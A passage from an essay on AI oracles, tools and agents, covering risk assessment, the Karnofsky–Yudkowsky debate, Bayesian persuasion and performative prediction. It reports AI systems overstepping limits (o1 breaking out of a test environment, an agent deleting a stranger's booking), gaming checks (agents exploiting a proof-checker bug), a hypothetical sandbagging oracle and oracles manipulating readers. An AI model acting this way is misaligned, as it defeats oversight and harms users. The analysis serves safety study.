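Somebody has to supply a threshold before anyone can act on a probability. Jeffrey compares betting with skating on a frozen lake. A gambler can match the stake to how sure she is, but a skater can't limit how far she falls through the ice. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about prediction models: a reported risk of 40% can't guide a decision if nobody knows whether that is high or low. A developer who removes the "high risk" label leaves the doctor and patient to decide what counts as high. They may be better placed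 to decide, but they may never have thought about it and may simply adopt whatever figure the vendor highlights. Showing how a system performs at many thresholds is a partial remedy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a model that assesses breast cell samples, on the grounds that a single threshold would represent only one preference.

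### Whose decision it is

Where the values in a description come from also affects whether the person who acts on it can call the decision their own. Zeiser separates three questions about responsibility. *Accountability* is about who deserves blame or punishment, *answerability* is about who can explain and justify the decision, and *attributability* is about whose values the decision expresses. The answers can differ, as when a manager takes the blame for a choice an employee made. Most writing on AI and responsibility is about blame, but Zeiser thinks attributability is the main problem with systems that support human decisions.

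Zeiser's example is Susan, the recruiter with the ranked list. When she reads every application herself, her choice expresses what she values on the company's behalf, including her wariness of workaholics. If she follows the tool's ranking without understanding what determined it, the decision is less hers, even though she formally made it. This is true even if the tool happens to share her values, because she must have been able to recognise and endorse the values behind the ranking. The loss is therefore separate from over-reliance, where the harm comes from following a wrong output.

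Zeiser considers three ways to keep the decision in Susan's hands. The designers could show her the tool's values so that she can endorse or reject them. Current explanation methods help only somewhat, since they may show which line of a CV raised the score but not why it should have. The designers could also let her adjust the values, and letting her set a threshold would do this for one of them. Or they could build a tool that leaves the value judgements to her.

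This third approach calls for a descriptive system. A prescriptive system, which recommends action, requires assumptions about the aim, the acceptable means of reaching it and how to weigh the side effects, while a descriptive system requires far fewer assumptions. A finding that a mole is "potentially cancerous" is compatible with removing it, watching it or doing nothing, and the people involved must choose according to their own values. This advantage is a reason to treat the two kinds of output differently, regardless of which is more often wrong.

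But Zeiser thinks description only partly protects ownership. Developers decide what to measure, how to sample the data and whether to apply some standard of fairness. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru studied commercial programs that classify gender from photographs and found the most errors for women with darker skin. The cause was largely unrepresentative data, which carelessness is enough to explain. Yet nobody could have corrected the data without some view of what fair representation requires.

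People also show their values in how they handle evidence. Part of what makes a doctor careful is how sure she insists on being before she rules out a disease. If she relies on an AI tool whose vendor has fixed that threshold, her patients get the vendor's degree of caution under her name.

Zeiser accepts the objection that everyone relies on other people's findings, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug without having repeated the trials. But Zeiser thinks machine learning may be worse, because developers make many of their choices by intuition rather than by a written method. The contrast is probably weaker than it sounds, given that seven expert pathologists had to vote on what they were looking at. Zeiser treats attributability as a matter of degree and leaves open which decisions need it. A patient choosing between survival with a disability and a greater chance of death plainly needs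 the choice to be her own, while a bank clerk who blocks a suspicious card payment perhaps doesn't need to express her character.

### An attempt to separate facts from policy

American regulators have tried to divide descriptions from decisions in practice, and Mayo (1988) recounts an episode that shows one reason why. In 1980 and early 1981, EPA staff assessed the danger of formaldehyde, a chemical that causes cancer in rats. New officials in the Reagan administration then rewrote the assessment. They erased the highest estimates of risk, gave less weight to the rat studies and emphasised human studies that had found no effect. Erasing estimates is tampering with a description, but any assessor has to decide how far to trust rat studies, and the answer depends partly on which mistake the assessor would rather make.

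In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from *risk management*, which chooses what to do about it given costs, law and politics. An assessment had four steps: finding out whether the substance causes harm, measuring how the harm varies with the dose, estimating how much of the substance people take in, and combining the results. The Council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct and to publish the assessment before choosing a regulation. It did not recommend moving assessment to a separate institution, because the people who assess a risk and those who manage it need to talk to each other.

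The Council acknowledged that assessment was not purely factual. When the science couldn't settle a question, such as whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats will also cause them in people, assessors had to choose among plausible assumptions, and that choice could involve policy. The Council proposed written guidelines that would fix these assumptions in advance for all chemicals. This makes it harder for officials to discount rat studies only when a particular chemical, such as formaldehyde, is under review. The assumptions still contain a value judgement, but people can see it and argue about it before they know which company it will hurt.

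Two later reports kept the distinction but changed the order of work. *Understanding Risk* (1996) warned that a technically sound assessment may answer a question that nobody affected by the decision was asking. It recommended that those people help frame the question at the start and stay involved throughout the analysis. *Science and Decisions* (2009) advised the EPA to set out its options first and then design an assessment to compare them. These are the judgements of expert committees, none of which measured whether the separation had improved regulation.

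The 2009 report also criticised the unstated assumption that chemicals without adequate test data carried no risk. Such chemicals tended to drop out of the estimates. A hospital makes the same assumption if its screen shows no flag for a patient whose records are too incomplete for the model to score.

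## The case for AI that only answers questions

The National Research Council kept risk assessment and risk management within the same agencies. AI designers can more thoroughly separate finding out from acting by building a system that can only answer questions. People then have to carry out every action themselves. Most of the writers who developed this idea were worried about systems far more intelligent than any person, but much of their argument also applies to an invoice agent.

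### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an AI that only answers questions, known as an oracle, such as physically confining it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. He argued that the group had neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of the critique. His model of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow, change or ignore. In his account, tools and agents both use the available data to calculate which action best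 serves a given goal. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that in most software programmers could separate the calculation from the execution, which would let them turn an agent into a tool by replacing the last instruction.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. The oracles he had read about either had dangerous goals and were confined to a box, or were carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would have no wants, because nobody had instructed it to bring anything about. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

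In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles, which answer questions, with two kinds of system that act. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a *sovereign* pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. Designers can confine an oracle more tightly than either, because it needs only a channel for its answers. But Bostrom also warned that an oracle would give great power to whoever asked the questions, with little protection against foolish use. He was doubtful about tools, which he defined as systems not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, wrote in summarising the argument that a strong enough search for solutions is more or less a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the habit of picturing very capable AI as a single rational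 agent and proposed thinking of it as a range of services.

### Two distinctions that people confuse

Karnofsky's tool gives recommendations. Its advice to a driver to "take the coast road" depends on a goal, usually the shortest journey time. Restricting a system to answers therefore doesn't restrict it to descriptions. An oracle differs from an agent in what it can do besides answering, but whether an answer is a description or a recommendation depends on its content.

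| | The output is a description | The output is a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The system only answers | A program compares an invoice with the supplier file and reports that the account numbers differ | Google Maps displays the fastest route |
| The system also acts | An agent logs in to a supplier's website, requests a new statement and reports which invoices are unpaid | An agent signs up for trials of three accounting packages and advises the department to buy one of them |

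A system can move from one row to the other while its outputs stay the same. Karnofsky mentions IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could instead have listed its candidate answers on a screen with a score for each. The answers are descriptions in both cases.

The agent that removed a stranger's gym reservation to find out whether it could move its user up the waiting list belongs in the lower left of the table. A rule that allowed it to give only descriptions would not have helped, because "yes, I can move you up" was a true description. Its access to the booking system should have been restricted. But restricting access does not fix a recommendation that serves a bad goal. If Google Maps always minimised journey time, it would give poor advice to a driver who is afraid of motorways, even though it can't steer the car.

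### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for building oracles looks like this:

1. An AI system can do harm only through some action in the world.
2. An oracle takes no action except answering.
3. People can judge its answers before acting on them.
4. Answers alone provide enough of the benefit of AI.

If all four hold, people can get most of the benefits of AI and still stop anything harmful before it happens. The same argument applies to Karnofsky's tool if displaying a plan counts as answering.

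### Whose action does the harm

The first premise is true, but someone else may take the action. If an agent reports a thief's account number as the supplier's, an honest clerk can send the thief the money. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), classifies a question-answering machine as an agent whose actions are texts. Its answers can change what people do and what they ask next, so a system rewarded for accurate predictions may have an incentive to manipulate people.

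A defender of oracles can reply that text has to pass through a person, who may refuse to act on it, while a bank transfer takes effect without that step. Genewein and colleagues grant something similar when they write that an oracle has less control than other agents. But this protection depends on the person's intentions. An accurate description of which payments nobody checks is useful to both an auditor and a thief.

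Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show that this problem can be unavoidable. They model a defender and an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses. An oracle can work out the best strategy for either of them, but it can't tell who is asking, so both can get the same advice. Let the table M list the defender's payoff for every pair of moves, let *p* be the probabilities with which she chooses her moves, and let *q* be the attacker's. Her average payoff is pᵀMq, which adds up the payoffs weighted by how likely each pair of moves is. Her best strategy is

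p* = the p that makes her payoff highest when the attacker chooses the worst q for her

Finding the defender's best strategy, p*, from scratch can be too hard for her, and finding the attacker's best strategy can be too hard for him. If the oracle publishes p*, the attacker can see which of his own moves do best against it. Except in rare borderline games, the number of these moves equals the number of moves the defender uses in p*, and he can find the right probabilities for them by solving a set of linear equations. Computer scientists believe this is an easier kind of problem than the original, at least for machines that do many calculations at once. So if the attacker can calculate as well as the defender and can solve such equations, an oracle that always gives her all the help she needs will always give him what he needs too.

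In a second model, the oracle only describes the situation and gives no advice. Treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one of them. A player who finds it alone gets all of it, and otherwise each gets half. Without help, each player gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, her average rises to three quarters, because the attacker searches the wrong place half the time. If it tells both, each gets half. In other games, withholding some facts can help the defender. In one with four possible situations, revealing all of them leaves her average at one half, but revealing only the two that favour her raises it to three quarters.

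The sides in a real conflict are rarely so perfectly opposed, and no real oracle has the unlimited abilities of the one in the model. The model also assumes that the oracle can't tell who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest changing that, for example by vetting users, as AI companies already do to some extent when they first release their most capable models. Vetting controls who uses a system, and a company would need it whether the system described the world or recommended action.

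### What a system does in order to answer

An oracle needs data and computing power to answer well, and both come from the outside world. Genewein and colleagues describe the argument that systems with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire energy and hardware. Accuracy is one such goal, and *Oracle AI*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives an argument that every oracle has it. Very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so a system that ends up with the correct ones must have selected them by some method. According to this argument, selecting for correctness is a kind of optimisation and therefore involves a goal.

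Karnofsky answered a version of this objection by proposing that a tool calculate the best action from the data it already has. It might also have a short list of safe ways to get more, such as querying a search engine. If it needed anything else, it would display a proposal to collect the data and explain why, and a person would decide. Over time, its operators could drop the reviews that had proved unnecessary. Dropping each one seems sensible on its own, but a company that dropped enough of them would end up with an agent.

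The reply is stronger than the objection suggests, because a system can have a goal about an answer without having one about the world. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that receives some axioms and a mathematical statement and tries to prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible. It may write and run any program in a virtual computer, and its operators restore it to its original state after every problem. This AI has a goal, but it has no information about power stations or people. But another commenter points out that the system is only as useful as the knowledge it receives, and that it grows more dangerous as its operators add facts about the Earth and human beings.

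Designers can also limit the resources a system uses. A participant in *Superintelligence 16* proposes giving the system a fixed amount of energy for each problem, enforced by a meter connected to a circuit breaker. Another participant objects that a deceptive system might pretend to fail on hard questions until its operators allowed it more energy than it needed. The first participant would then require a record of the computation and have the operators inspect parts of it, without the system being able to predict which ones. The participants leave open whether such inspection would still work for very complex problems.

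A more basic worry is that developers don't fully choose what machine learning produces. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Because o1 could run commands, the example doesn't show that a model could break out if its only output were text on a screen. But few current products are so limited. Genewein and colleagues note that standard practice now includes tool use and software that lets a model work as an agent. Anyone who relies on the second premise should therefore check what the system can access, rather than trust the vendor's description.

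### Judging an answer before acting on it

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). One of his main points was that displaying a plan doesn't make it understandable. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, advised moving a pawn, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Similarly, an AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could work out whether the protein would even fold into the predicted shape. After a dozen such answers, users would have to either take them on faith or demand plans they could understand.

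Users may also not see the options they would have preferred. Google Maps doesn't compare every route, because that would take too long. Yudkowsky points out that some fast search methods guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best one, and the route they find depends on the details of the method. Harder problems lack even that guarantee. A driver who rejects the suggested route still can't choose a better one that the search never found.

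Armstrong thinks nearly the whole difficulty lies in the AI's summary of its plan. A plan for curing a disease might start with an algorithm to run, a laboratory to fund and an email to a politician. Nobody could tell from those steps where the plan would lead, so people would judge it by the AI's own summary. The designers then have to define a good summary. If they define it as one that people will later agree was good, a plan that changes people's minds for the worse can score well. They can't solve this by having people compare summaries, because nobody knows what the summaries leave out. Armstrong sees one real advantage over an agent in that people could stop a plan after its first obviously terrible step. But a plan that people will abandon doesn't achieve its goal, so the search will favour plans they won't want to stop until it is too late. He concludes that a tool is only slightly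 safer than an agent, and prefers an oracle.

Some answers are nevertheless much easier to check than to find, and Bostrom suggested that even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for questions with such answers. Mathematics is the best example so far. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A mathematician who doesn't follow the proof can still rely on it once she has confirmed that the theorem is the one she asked about. An experiment by Paglieri and others, which Genewein and colleagues describe, shows why she needs to confirm this. AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

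Whether people can judge an answer depends on the question. A clerk can confirm an account number by phone in five minutes. Chemists can make a proposed protein and measure its shape, and doctors can then test it on a few patients before treating thousands, but that test already means acting on the answer on a small scale. Nobody can test a forecast of what a pension reform will do over forty years before the reform is due. The kind of output also matters, because a person may be able to reject the goal behind a recommendation without understanding the predictions. A patient who can't follow the statistics behind "choose treatment B" can still say that she would rather avoid a high risk of death. But she has to know what goal the recommendation was meant to serve, and that can be hidden as easily in a tool as in an agent.

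### Whether answers are enough

The fourth premise has held up least well since 2012. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. On this view, all problems are problems of choosing actions and learning from the results. A system that decides which data to gather and what to try next will learn more than one that waits for people to decide. It also saves time for people who would otherwise carry out its suggestions.

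Karnofsky argued that nearly all software works as a tool or can easily do so. Yudkowsky replied that this impression comes from looking only at the software people see. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In such cases, asking a person isn't worth the time it takes. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, said that at work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He needed long experience to do this without causing damage, and the results still sometimes surprised him.

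Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), accepts that people will have an incentive to build agents but doesn't think this makes research on oracles pointless. Byrnes assumes that someone has worked out how to build a safe oracle, and gives five replies:

- If an oracle isn't capable enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, or how to build a safe agent, and make the changes themselves.
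- However capable a safe AI is, someone will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. Society will have to agree to stop somewhere, and it might as well stop at oracles.
- Turning an oracle into an agent that roams freely should take more technical work than removing the restraints from a cautious agent, which a single rogue employee might manage.
- "Nothing except output pixels onto a screen" is a clear rule that outside auditors might be able to verify. No comparably clear rule says how cautious an agent must be.
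- The arrangement may only have to last until better ideas replace it. (Byrnes hates this argument but finds some truth in it.)

Readers objected most to the clear rule. Kaj Sotala, one of those readers, expected that a company that had profited from each upgrade would insist that the next one still fell short of general intelligence and was therefore outside the ban. Others doubted that anyone could build an oracle that wasn't secretly an agent. Byrnes had assumed this was possible without arguing for it. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

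Events since then have weakened the third reply in particular. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) looks back at Karnofsky's forecast that tools should be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. He was partly right, because large language models reached the public mainly as systems that answered questions. But developers then turned the same models into agents by connecting them to other software, which proved technically easy. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the further worry that a model that only plans well, though fairly harmless in itself, will speed up the arrival of capable agents. Karnofsky's point about replacing a single instruction therefore counts against him, since anyone can also replace it to turn a tool into an agent.

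In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still consider superhuman intelligence without agency possible in theory, and they mention Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without trying to change it. But they expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive. Mattsson and colleagues likewise expect market pressure against any deliberate limit on what users can get from an AI, though they think people might accept one in favourable economic and political conditions. Now that agents have spread, nobody can count on developers to stop at oracles voluntarily. A ban like the one Byrnes had in mind would also be harder to introduce than in 2019, because it would have to stop the development of products that customers already use, rather than mostly preventing things nobody had built.

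However, the popularity of agents doesn't prove that answers have too little value. Many of the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are things a person could receive on a screen, such as proofs, chip designs and drug candidates. Some came from groups of agents, but a company can run agents inside a closed computer system and let only their answers out, which makes the system an oracle to the people outside.

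However, the largest savings come from work that people don't check. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated about 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer reviewing the result at 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Automatic tests can replace much of that review, but then accepting the answer depends on the tests rather than on a person's judgment. A company can therefore satisfy both the third and fourth premises only where checking takes much less effort than doing the work.

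A department that keeps its AI from paying invoices is often protected by its own restriction. Suppose the AI prepares 400 invoices a week and a clerk spends two minutes checking and paying each one. That takes about 13 hours a week. A competitor that lets its agent pay will save those hours, but it will bear the loss if a thief tricks the agent. By contrast, a developer that fears a catastrophe from very capable agents can't protect itself from other developers' systems by confining its own.

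## How answers influence events without recommending anything

A company that stops its AI from paying invoices still acts on what the AI reports. Those reports can influence the company's decisions even when they are true and contain no advice. For example, whoever designs the system decides which facts people see and in what order. A forecast can also change the event it describes, because people respond to it.

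### The prosecutor who never lies

Selecting information can influence even a perfectly rational audience. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5. The model assumes that she also convicts at exactly 0.5, where she is indifferent. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. By law he must report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

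Without an investigation she acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Incriminating result | Clear result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |

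After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so the judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent. She decides 70 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

The usual checks on descriptions would find nothing wrong here, because every report is accurate. If the prosecutor stated probabilities of guilt instead of results, he would say 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, and he would be perfectly calibrated. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that whatever a designer can achieve with an honest investigation, he can achieve with one whose results are recommended actions that the judge always follows. Relabelling the two results "convict" and "acquit" would change nothing. This supports the sceptics' complaint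 about rewording, since the prosecutor would win just as many convictions under a ban on recommendations.

The prosecutor's power is limited because the judge's beliefs must average out at the 30% she started with, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). If she convicts only when the probability of guilt reaches *t*, he can get convictions in at most 0.3/*t* of cases, which is 60% for a threshold of 0.5 and 33% for 0.9. Choosing the tests herself would protect her better than raising the threshold. An invoice agent whose developers rewarded it for prompt payment might learn to run the checks that most forged invoices pass, and then truthfully report that an invoice had passed. The department can prevent this by setting the list of checks before any invoice arrives, much as the National Research Council wanted agencies to settle their assumptions before they assessed a particular chemical.

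### What current models do with true facts

Language models present the same facts differently when they are given a goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each included three facts in favour and three against, all true within the scenario. Twelve model configurations summarised each set of facts twice. One prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model a role in an institution and told it what the institution wanted, such as more customers.

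The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Even in the model that changed most, the balance between favourable and adverse facts shifted by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. But all the models moved favourable facts forward. Across all pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the share in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. The wording changed too. A model could call a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", which makes the same number sound small. Giannouris and colleagues measured the summaries, not their effect on readers. The models also had only six facts to summarise, which fit easily into a paragraph. A model summarising 400 product reviews has to leave most of them out, so selection probably matters more there.

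In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for it. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. An automatic fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims as false under this instruction, against 22.8% without it, so the remaining falsehoods may explain part of the rise. Still, mostly accurate conversations moved people towards theories that were nearly all false. Requiring truth is worthwhile because it removed most of the effect, but it is not sufficient on its own.

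### Where a summary stands on the page

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would reach the same belief whatever order she heard the evidence in, but ordinary readers may not. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people and four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes disagreed.

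The AI summary had about twice as much influence when people read it before the reviews. It moved their attitude in its direction by an estimated 0.89 points when it came first and 0.39 when it came second. For willingness to buy, the shifts were 0.82 and 0.38. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Averaged across the summary and the reviews, putting the summary first added 0.25 points to the shift in attitude and 0.22 to the shift in willingness to buy.

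Participants didn't fully notice the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, yet it influenced them more in 27 to 28%. When the two sources disagreed, people sided with the reviews, so readers who scroll down to the reviews may correct a misleading first impression, but many readers of real summaries never do.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of Amazon's own summaries, because the researchers reversed judgements in them by hand ("fast" autofocus became "slow"), which made them more one-sided than usual. They also measured the shift right after each source, not the difference in final ratings. But because the summary had the same words in both positions, the design isolates an effect of position that a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check can't detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms might show the summary after some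 of the reviews. A company could add that to its promotion rule for summaries, though people who use summaries to save time would lose some of the benefit.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a hospital's model flags patients who have a 30% chance of assaulting someone, and a guard is sent to each, which prevents two in three assaults. Only 10% of these patients then assault anyone, so a calibration test would make the model appear to overestimate the risk threefold. If its developers lowered the estimate to 10%, these patients would no longer be flagged, no guards would be sent, and the assault rate would return to 30%. The original forecast was accurate for patients without a guard, but the observed rate was lower because staff acted on the forecast.

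A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits the term to Perdomo and others in 2020, and traces the worry about oracles to a paper from 2017. By then, social scientists had argued for decades over whether a public prediction could be correct if people reacted to it.

An answer *p* is *self-consistent* if it is still right after people have heard it:

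P(event given that *p* is announced) = *p*

If the chance of the event changes without jumps as the announced probability changes, at least one announcement will match the true chance. After an announcement of 0 the true chance can't be lower than the announced one, and after an announcement of 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some value from 0 to 1. If the chance can jump, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose a forged invoice will cost a department money with probability 0.9 unless someone stops the payment, and staff stop every payment for which the AI puts the chance of loss at 0.5 or more. Announcing 0.5 or more reduces the chance to 0, and announcing anything lower leaves it at 0.9, so every number the AI could announce is wrong.

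A more common problem is that several answers are right. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1. Announcing 0.9 likewise makes it 0.9, and announcing 0.8 makes it 0.8, but 0.8 is unstable. Under Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction, announcing 0.75 gives a chance of about 0.74, and announcing each new figure in turn would lead down to 0.1. Announcing 0.85 gives slightly more than 0.85, and repeating the process leads up to 0.9.

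All three answers pass the scoring test for descriptions, but an oracle that picks one also chooses what will happen to the founder. She asked only what would happen, so her question gives the oracle no basis for preferring one answer over the others.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

Scoring the oracle for accuracy doesn't settle the matter, and may make it worse. A common score is the squared error, (*p* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. As long as forecasts don't affect events, a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call scores with this property *proper*. If the announcement *p* leads to a true chance *g*, the expected error is

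g · (1 − p)² + (1 − g) · p²

Heitzig's formula then gives these results for the founder:

| Announced probability | Chance of success afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well, although one means probable failure and the other probable success. Forecasts of certain failure and certain success score better still, even though each is off by five percentage points, because announcing them makes the outcome easier to predict. An oracle that maximised its score would therefore tell the founder that she was certain to succeed or certain to fail.

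Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the best-scoring answer isn't self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, some proper scores bring the best answer as close to self-consistency as desired, but they penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can guarantee this closeness. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that avoids it in a model of yes-or-no questions.

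Training procedures can help where scores alone can't. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest treating the last outcome as fixed, adjusting the next forecast to match it, and repeating. For the founder, a first forecast of 0.4 would lead to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.1. The final forecast is self-consistent, and the oracle reaches it without preferring one future to another. But the first forecast determines which future she gets, since starting at 0.85 would have led to 0.9. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that they can't all gain by making the world easier to predict.

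### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The incentive to steer events arises only if the score depends on events that the answer has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, break this link with what they call a *counterfactual oracle*. It works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. With some small probability, the system erases the answer from view. An automatic process keeps a copy, waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
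3. Otherwise the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is therefore I · S, where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't gain reward by manipulating readers, because it gets none when anyone reads its answer. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

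Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction therefore made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

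Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world the reader isn't in. The oracle assumes the founder never learns its answer, but she knew when she asked that she would read it. In Heitzig's example, her chance without an answer is 0.4, so the oracle reports 0.4. Once she and her investors have read that, the chance is 0.31. An investor who took 0.4 as a forecast would be too optimistic by nine percentage points.

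The objection is strong when readers want to know what will actually happen, but much weaker for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. For the forged invoice, the counterfactual answer is 0.9, which gives staff the information they need even though no self-consistent answer exists. The hospital likewise needs the 30%, not the 10% that remains once the guard has come. Both figures need the label "if nobody acts on this" so that no one later mistakes the warning for a failed forecast.

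The design has practical drawbacks. Whenever the system erases an answer, somebody has to go without it, so erasing violence flags leaves some nurses unwarned. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by erasing answers only inside the world model that the AI uses for planning, but then the answers depend on how good that model is. The automatic process must also be able to score answers to the question. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer has been erased. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question in the meantime, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

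### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. In the extreme case, it can reply only "yes" or "no". The answers are meant to be too short to contain a message that could persuade someone to release a dangerous AI. The oracle's reward must depend on the current question alone, or it might spread such a message over several answers. Two oracles could also split a message between them. Even if a five-bit answer is safe, combining five bits from each of two oracles may not be, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

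This does little to help the founder. An oracle that can say only "10%" or "90%" still chooses between failure and success, and both answers have the same expected score. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the problem and recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Which share will rise most next week may be one of these questions if enough investors follow the answer.

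Their recommendation is useful well beyond this design, because it identifies descriptions that need no protection against performative effects. The account number printed on an invoice stays the same whatever the AI reports, and so does the tumour in a scan. Extractions therefore rarely need this protection, while forecasts of people's behaviour often need it, especially when those people read the forecasts. A promotion rule could use this distinction to decide which descriptions need more than an accuracy check.

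### Leaving the choice to audited code

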